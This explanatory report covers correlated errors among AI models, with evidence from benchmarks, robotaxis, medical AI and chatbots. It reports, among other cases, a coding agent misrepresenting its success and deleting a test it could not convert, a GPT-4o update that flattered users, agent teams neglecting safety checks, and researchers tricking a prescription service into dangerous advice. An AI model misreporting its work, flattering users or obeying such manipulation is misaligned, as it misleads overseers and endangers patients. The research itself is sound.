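Using models from several companies may not prevent shared errors, even though the models' weights differ. Companies train on much of the same public text, and many smaller developers adapt the same freely available base model. Some also train their models on the outputs of other companies' models, which can pass on errors along with knowledge.

In the largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, HELM and one run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. This excludes agreement on correct answers, which is common between good models.

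| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | If they guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2 points more often on HELM. A shared architecture (the basic design of the network) added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

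On the HELM benchmark, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A hospital that bought both models for diversity would in effect have two copies of the same one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which corrects for chance:

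κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement on a question is the product of the two models' probabilities for each option, summed over the options. Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. κ is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree with complete confidence.

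Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate groups had higher κ. Together, the two studies found fewer errors and more overlap among those that remained, as the claim about automation predicts.

Part of this overlap may come from the tests. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and better models may tend to choose those. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline. If the answer key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain the whole trend.

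Studies from 2026 have mostly found that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The correlation was 0.78 on the 414 questions without signs of leaked answers in the training data, so leaks do not explain the result.

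*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. The evidence is thin because the comparison covered 46 questions and some results were not statistically significant.

The clearest exception is *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which scored how far several models' answers deviated from a standard on 62 tasks. The correlation between scores averaged 0.90 within a cluster of weaker models but was only 0.12 between the two best models, Claude and Gemini. With 62 tasks, their true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36. Even 0.36 is far below 0.77, so two leading models can be fairly independent on some kinds of work. A buyer has to measure how much the models' errors overlap on the task in question.

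### What shared errors do to a majority vote

If five models make errors independently, each on 20% of questions, a majority of them will be wrong on less than 6% of questions. If all five give the same wrong answers to the same questions, a majority vote will still be wrong on 20%.

On the Colombian law test, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting doesn't identify which one. When several weaker models choose the same tempting wrong option, they outvote a better one.

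*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites a finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading AI judges provides only about as much information as two independent votes. By the formula for effective sample size, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth only about 2.3 independent votes.

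Choosing the panel carefully can help. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended questions. They measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together, since answers with similar patterns compress better as a pair. After correcting for length and character frequency, they used the result to choose groups of five models that differed as much as possible.

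On separate tests, majority votes by these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than majority votes by equally capable groups. The gain is modest for a search through more than 500,000 possible groups, but the search required no answer key for the task.

### AI models that check other models

Many companies use one model to check another's work, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. The check fails when both models accept the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues give the formula for how often this happens. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

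P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

This adds a term for shared failures to the one for independent failures, as the beta-factor model does for safety equipment. Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, there is a 4% chance that both accept a given false claim. With a correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues found between models of the same family in one of their measurements, that chance rises to 9.8%. With 0.26, the average between families, it is 8.2%.

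The actual gain from mixing families was even smaller. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with public weights on true and false statements, using two methods to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. With the other, mixed-family pairs did slightly worse, jointly accepting 8.9% against 8.4% for same-family pairs. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so a company would gain more by finding an accurate reviewer than by insisting on one from a different family.

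A second reviewer is still useful when its errors are correlated with the first's. Suppose half of all claims are false, and each model accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. About 18% of the claims that one model accepts are then false. Among claims that both models accept, about 5% are false if their errors are independent, and about 10% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36. People who see two approvals may assume the 5% rate even when the errors are correlated.

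These tests used fixed statements. A model may also favour answers like its own when it reviews another model's written work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy explains part of this link, but it remained significant for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

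Kim and colleagues found a similar distortion on HELM. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers as wrong whenever they got the question wrong themselves. A company using such a judge to choose its next model could reject the better candidate.

### When nine copies check less than one

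AI agents working in a team can also fail together because each leaves the checking to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's models write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both with the test patients, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

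Either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight coders wrote the program, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, writing a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other four models. Tests of a single agent therefore do not show how a team of its copies will behave.

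The coders tended to stay within their own part of the job. Teams were less likely to test the whole sepsis program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. On the news task, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

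Another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour from their transcripts, so the explanation depends partly on one model's judgement of related models. The researchers limited this problem by requiring a quotation to support each label. They did not test teams of different models, so it is unclear whether the agents neglected the checks because they were copies of the same model or because they had divided the work. People in teams also neglect checks, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

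### How a better algorithm can make everyone's decisions worse

Shared errors can do harm even if nothing breaks down. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied firms that compete to hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the best remaining person on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm regardless of what the others do, yet all would be better off if none used it.

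A small invented example shows how. Two firms each hire one of three applicants, and only one applicant, Ada, is good. A firm's own ranking puts her first 60% of the time, and the algorithm puts her first 66% of the time. Each puts her second 20% of the time, and when she is second, the other two applicants are equally likely to be first.

If both firms rank the applicants themselves, the firm that chooses first hires Ada 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the second firm has a 70% chance of hiring her: 60% because she is first on its own list, and 10% because she is second to the person the first firm hired. Ada therefore gets a job 88% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, and Ada gets a job 86% of the time.

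| Ranking method | Each firm's chance of hiring Ada | Chance that either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms rank for themselves | 44% | 88% |
| One uses the algorithm | 48.2% with it, 41.9% without | 90.1% |
| Both use the algorithm | 43% | 86% |

A firm gains by switching to the algorithm whether its rival does its own ranking (48.2% instead of 44%) or has already switched (43% instead of 41.9%). Both therefore switch and end up with 43%, less than the 44% they started with. Together they would do best if only one used the algorithm, but the other would then gain by switching too.

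Sharing an algorithm does not always make hiring worse. In one standard model of how people rank things, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in some cases with many applicants it is better to share. The losses can also be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example in which the algorithm lowers the total value of the firms' hires by about 4%, and another with three firms in which each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the firms' own rankings, everyone gains from using it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that sharing an algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

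Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. When 20 firms using different models each interviewed their top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% would have got none, and if they had all used the same model, 75% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the difference from random choice may not all be unfair.

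When the researchers then let the firms compete for applicants, the firms made the worst hires if they all used one model and the best if they used the newest models from different companies. The newest models had more similar errors than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy mattered more. Applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they wanted when all firms used the same model, because the few applicants the model favoured had several offers to choose from.

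Firms could also share a ranking that combines many separate evaluations. In simulations in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), firms that did this made the best hires, slightly better than those of firms that each used their own algorithm and better by a wider margin than those of firms that shared a single algorithm. The advantage comes from the number of independent evaluations, and language models may provide far fewer of these than there are models.

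## What has happened where AI took over driving or medical decisions?

Robotaxis are the clearest test so far of whether AI replaces frequent independent errors with rare correlated ones in everyday use, because police, insurers and researchers have counted human drivers' crashes for decades and the cars in a robotaxi fleet run much the same software. Most of the evidence concerns Alphabet's Waymo, which has carried the public in driverless cars in Phoenix since 2020 and now operates in several other American cities.

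### How often Waymo's cars crash

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number it would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The counts below were calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
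|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three serious crashes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from 85% to 99% even if the human figure were exact. The range for crashes with any injury is narrower, from 79% to 85%.

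The human crash rate is the less certain figure in the comparison. Police never hear about many crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most, because some streets are much more dangerous than others. The human rate excludes freeways.

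Earlier peer-reviewed studies found similar reductions over fewer miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites one covering 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers. A later study of 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. As IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, its researchers took the crash reports that robotaxi companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These were 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. Waymo's driverless cars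 had 64 of them in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same cities. Allowing for chance variation in that count, the reduction could be between 59% and 75%.

The IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 35% below the human rate in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures probably differ partly because the IIHS included crashes that only damaged vehicles. Waymo's sensors are expensive, so a light knock can exceed the damage threshold for a police report. Companies also report nearly all qualifying crashes, while people report only about half of theirs.

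*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims, which don't depend on what drivers tell the police. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

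Crashes therefore became much less frequent by all three ways of counting. The remaining crashes are also more alike. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell from an expected 404 to 15, but rear-end injury crashes fell only from an expected 169 to 88. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so many of these may be human drivers running into a Waymo. Some feature of the software, such as early braking, could be making these crashes more likely, which would give them a common cause, but we can't tell from the published counts.

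### The same fault in every car

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and children are getting on or off. Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. The company finished installing corrected software on 17 November 2025 and issued a recall in December. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the correction. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions.

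The correction clearly didn't eliminate the problem, but it may still have had some effect. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, compared with 171 million in all the years before, so they had many more chances to meet a bus. People had also begun to watch for the problem.

Freeway construction zones led to two rounds of recalls. In June 2026, after incidents in San Francisco and Phoenix, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars that all had the same fault, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). The cars in those incidents had driven past signs closing the ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) reports that this was the company's fourth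 recall in 28 months.

In November, Waymo issued two more recalls on the same day, both covering all 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One again concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that cars had entered closed lanes 11 times and that Waymo was keeping them off freeways until it had a fix.

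California had already barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways a few days earlier. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the state acted because three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. The state called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the closed-lane fault had caused no collisions or injuries.

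Like the missed alarm in Baxter's infusion pumps, these faults are in every unit but mostly cause incidents one at a time. Eleven entries among 4,488 cars is about one for every 400 cars. Incidents could still cluster if several cars entered the same badly marked closure on a busy route in one night.

Human drivers also pass stopped buses and enter closed lanes, but none of these accounts compares the incidents with how often they do so. The recalls therefore show that many of Waymo's remaining errors share a cause, but not that its cars make these errors more often than people do. The low crash rate also doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on freeways, because the human drivers in Waymo's comparison were on other roads.

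### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Many of Waymo's cars stopped at intersections at the same time and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo said afterwards that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sends a request to remote staff to confirm what the sensors have detected. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for an answer.

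A safeguard that works well for independent problems can fail when everyone needs it at once. In an invented example, 1,000 driverless cars each ask remote staff for help once every ten hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. Two people can nearly always keep up. If a power cut makes every car send a request every five minutes, the company needs 200 people. Human drivers' errors are also correlated in a power cut, because the same dark traffic lights confuse everyone, but the drivers don't have to wait for a shared office to answer.

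The power cut caused many failures at once, but their main known effect was delay. People could have died if the blocked streets had held up ambulances or fire engines. None of the recalls involved extreme harm either.

By Waymo's own figures, its cars had been in about 841 fewer injury crashes by June 2026 than human drivers would have been, and 55 fewer serious ones. A faulty update to 4,488 cars would cancel the first benefit if it put about one car in five into an injury crash before the company stopped the fleet. It would cancel the second if it put only about one in 80 into a serious crash. A fault that made cars misread traffic lights might conceivably cause that many serious crashes within hours.

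The 271 million miles are weak evidence about how likely this is, because cars that receive the same bad update count as little more than one observation. By the rule of three, about six years of driverless service without such a disaster would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one every two years. The fleet was also much smaller for most of those years, so a fault would have done less harm.

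### AI as the second reader in breast screening

Researchers can measure errors in breast screening because many cancers that radiologists miss are found before the next screening, as "interval cancers". In standard European practice, two radiologists read every mammogram.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could do part of this work. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and it marked suspicious areas for them. In the control group, two readers examined each mammogram without AI.

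*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial of 105,934 women, 19 of whom the researchers excluded from the analysis. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026).

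ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this difference as a 12% reduction. But the rates correspond to about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from about 0.65 to 1.18. The trial's purpose was to show that AI support was not appreciably worse than two readers, and it succeeded.

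The trial also measured sensitivity, the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while 98.5% of healthy women in both groups got a correct all-clear, according to epocrates. Together with the number of interval cancers, the sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, a difference of about 80, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers found with AI might have been found at the next screening, and some might have grown too slowly ever to cause harm.

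The trial's design could make errors by the AI and the radiologist more correlated. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the mammogram, probably with no mark on the tumour. Radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, so the missing mark may make the radiologist more likely to overlook the tumour. But any cancers missed this way and found within two years were counted among the trial's interval cancers, and there were too few of them to make the AI group do worse overall.

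A trial like this is unlikely to include a rare shared fault, such as an update that lowers the scores of one type of tumour. Detecting such a fault from interval cancers would be slow. A clinic that screens 20,000 women a year should expect about 31 interval cancers. A fault that raised the number by a fifth would add about six, roughly the size of an ordinary year's random variation, and some would take two years to appear. Checking the scores would be quicker. If an update halved the share of women with high scores, a clinic that tracked the scores could notice within days.

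### A diagnosis from simulated patients

Microsoft's MAI-DxO works with less human involvement. It chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, then gives a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in the journal Science that tested the system and generalist physicians on the same kinds of simulated case. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

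MAI-DxO therefore made about 73% fewer errors on the hard cases and 62% fewer on the typical ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians, who in a hospital could ask a specialist. The journal also publishes its cases partly because they are puzzling. But the system also had a large lead on the emergency cases, so unusual cases alone cannot explain its advantage.

Tests on simulated cases can't show how many errors a shared fault would cause in use. If the system always misses a disease, it gets one test case wrong, however many people have the disease. Suppose 500 of a hospital's 100,000 emergency patients each year have that disease. The system would misdiagnose all 500, while physicians who missed the disease half the time would diagnose 250 correctly, and some of them might alert their colleagues. The hospital might still be better off with the system, which would make about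 33,000 fewer errors overall if the test results held in practice.

The test also can't show what happens when a blood sample is mislabeled or a record is out of date. Physicians get such cases wrong too, but a faulty connection to the hospital's records could give the system wrong information about every patient.

The system's design may provide little protection against shared errors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 paper about an earlier version, describes one language model playing a panel of five doctors, one of whom challenges the others' conclusions. If the same model plays all five, a false belief in its weights may affect the challenger too. Microsoft could measure part of this risk by running each case many times, as Hägele and colleagues did with other models, to see which diagnoses the system misses every time and which only occasionally.

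### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI service called Doctronic. A state programme lets Utah waive certain rules while a company tests a new technology. The patient chooses a drug, answers a few questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the service to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed. The service can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled or addictive substances. It can renew 191 drugs, including treatments for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma.

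Human review decreases in stages. At first, a physician must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. To leave this stage, the system has to handle at least 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes, according to Deseret News (2026). Accounts of the next stage differ. Nonalgorithmic reports that physicians will review the next 1,000 requests in each group retrospectively, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample.

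In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review its recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. The company prefers to quote the share of cases in which at least one of the two approved, which was 97%. Because one approval is enough, adding a second reviewer can raise this figure but not lower it. If physicians approved renewals at random half the time, two of them would reach 75% by this measure.

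The remaining 28% of requests went to a clinician. Physicians thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of those cases. This suggests that it errs towards refusing renewals, which is the safer direction, although a patient who runs out of heart medicine is also at risk.

By the end of September the service had received 2,317 requests and the AI had completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic, which cites data that journalists obtained from the state. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. If the AI completed all 13, that is more than 2% of its completed renewals. Nobody knows whether this is worse than the rate for doctors, because the pilot doesn't measure how often two physicians would object to another doctor's renewals.

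Doctronic reports no adverse events. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits. Even 600 renewals without a serious incident would rule out only a serious-incident rate above about one in 200. The state has since begun its own review of the results, with ten volunteer clinicians.

### Errors that a reviewing doctor may not see

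The Utah pilot has produced too few renewals to show whether the errors are correlated, but its design suggests where shared faults could come from. The 191 drugs fall into nine classes of about 21 each, so if requests were spread evenly, the 250 renewals reviewed in each class would include only about 12 for each drug. A rule that was wrong for one uncommon drug could easily go unnoticed before the company reduced the reviews, and every patient who took that drug would then be at risk.

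Changes to the system are another possible source of correlated errors. A co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. Such a change would affect every patient who uses the service, while a doctor who becomes less cautious affects only their own patients.

The physicians' review may also miss what the system misses. According to Fierce Healthcare, physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI doesn't ask about a recent hospital stay, the reviewing physician may not learn of it either. Wiener's pilots had a similar problem with the moving map.

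Several of the drugs, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, also require blood tests. Nonalgorithmic quotes a commentary in JAMA Internal Medicine that found no public evidence that the system can see laboratory results: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' health records, and compared the service with the limited information that clinicians often have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair, but the information clinicians lack differs from one practice to the next, while Doctronic would lack the same information for every patient.

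The resulting errors could be hard to detect. A patient whose thyroid dose should have changed may become tired or develop palpitations months later, but these symptoms are so common that neither the patient nor the doctor would suspect the renewal. The head of the state's medical licensing board has said that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The board also called for the pilot's suspension, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

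About a month earlier, security researchers had tricked the system behind the service into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios. The state replied that its safeguards greatly limit the danger to typical users and block controlled drugs. An attack of this kind would mostly affect the person who carried it out, unless someone found a way to change what the system does for other patients.

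The pilot is growing before these questions have been answered. By October, Utah had agreements with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had joined, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Several competing services could make a fault in one easier to spot, because its decisions on similar patients would differ from the others'. They would help less if the companies had built them on the same underlying model.

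## Do chatbots and AI agents fail one user at a time or all at once?

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault in a popular chatbot can reach far more people than a fault in Utah's prescription service or a hospital's pumps. But chatbots also make many ordinary mistakes, most of which reach one user at a time.

### How often a model guesses

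The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures what models do when they don't know the answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, drawn from academic and industry sources. A model can answer a question or decline to. The firm's "hallucination rate" ignores the questions the model gets right and looks only at the rest:

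hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

If a model gets 70 questions out of 100 right, a rate of 59% means it gives wrong answers to about 18 of the other 30 and declines the rest, so the rate is not the share of all its answers that are wrong. With the same knowledge and a rate of 4%, it would give about one wrong answer and decline nearly all of the 30.

Rates in fall 2026 covered almost exactly that range. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis and two of its announcements, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

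| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | not given | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

LFM3-1.7B is tiny by current standards but guesses far less often than GPT-6.2 Astra, so a low guessing rate is not a sign of wide knowledge. Training also affects how often a model guesses. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that most tests don't penalize wrong answers, which rewards companies for building models that attempt every question.

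The firm's overall score adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores refusals, so zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13 out of 100, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right. Even if it had answered all the others wrong, it would have scored 58. The firm has revised the test, so the two scores are not exactly comparable, but the revision alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

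A model that makes more errors can still score higher. Suppose one model gets 79% of questions right and answers half of the rest wrongly, which is about 10 wrong answers per 100 questions and a score of about 68. Another gets 60% right and answers 4% of the rest wrongly, which is fewer than two wrong answers and a score of about 58. Someone writing a quiz would choose the first model, but a pharmacist who can look up whatever the model declines to answer might well choose the second.

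Other tests give very different numbers, and a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4% the same afternoon. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate.

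Agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, make ordinary errors too. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions of AI agents working on software and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of them. In one session, the agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it could not convert.

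Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so whether their errors are correlated depends partly on what people ask. If 50,000 people each ask about a different obscure fact and the model gets all of them wrong, each error reaches one person. If they all ask about the same new tax rule and the model has it wrong, they all get the same bad advice, perhaps in the same week.

These results show that errors remain frequent in absolute terms. Without a human error rate for comparison, they don't show whether people make more or fewer errors with a chatbot than they did with a search engine or a colleague.

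### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o in ChatGPT with an updated version on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people and telling them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

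The cause was a change in training. OpenAI first trains a model on good example answers. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals score qualities such as correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

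The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the clicks probably pushed the model further toward flattery.

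OpenAI had four kinds of check that could have stopped the update.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, not flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off |

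OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in the tests it used to decide on a launch, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its expert testers did not identify the problem either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease, and later called that "the wrong call".

The user trial was a weak check for flattery because it relied on much the same information as the training. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so if flattery earns thumbs-up clicks, it raises both the model's reward in training and its result in the trial. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were more useful than they seemed because they came from a different source.

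The trial is also a reason to expect less from releasing changes to a few users first, a safeguard that the next section examines. OpenAI let a small group use the new version before everyone else, and the group's reaction encouraged the company to go ahead with the release.

After the release, OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the model and what they said about it, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night the company removed much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. The episode lasted about five days.

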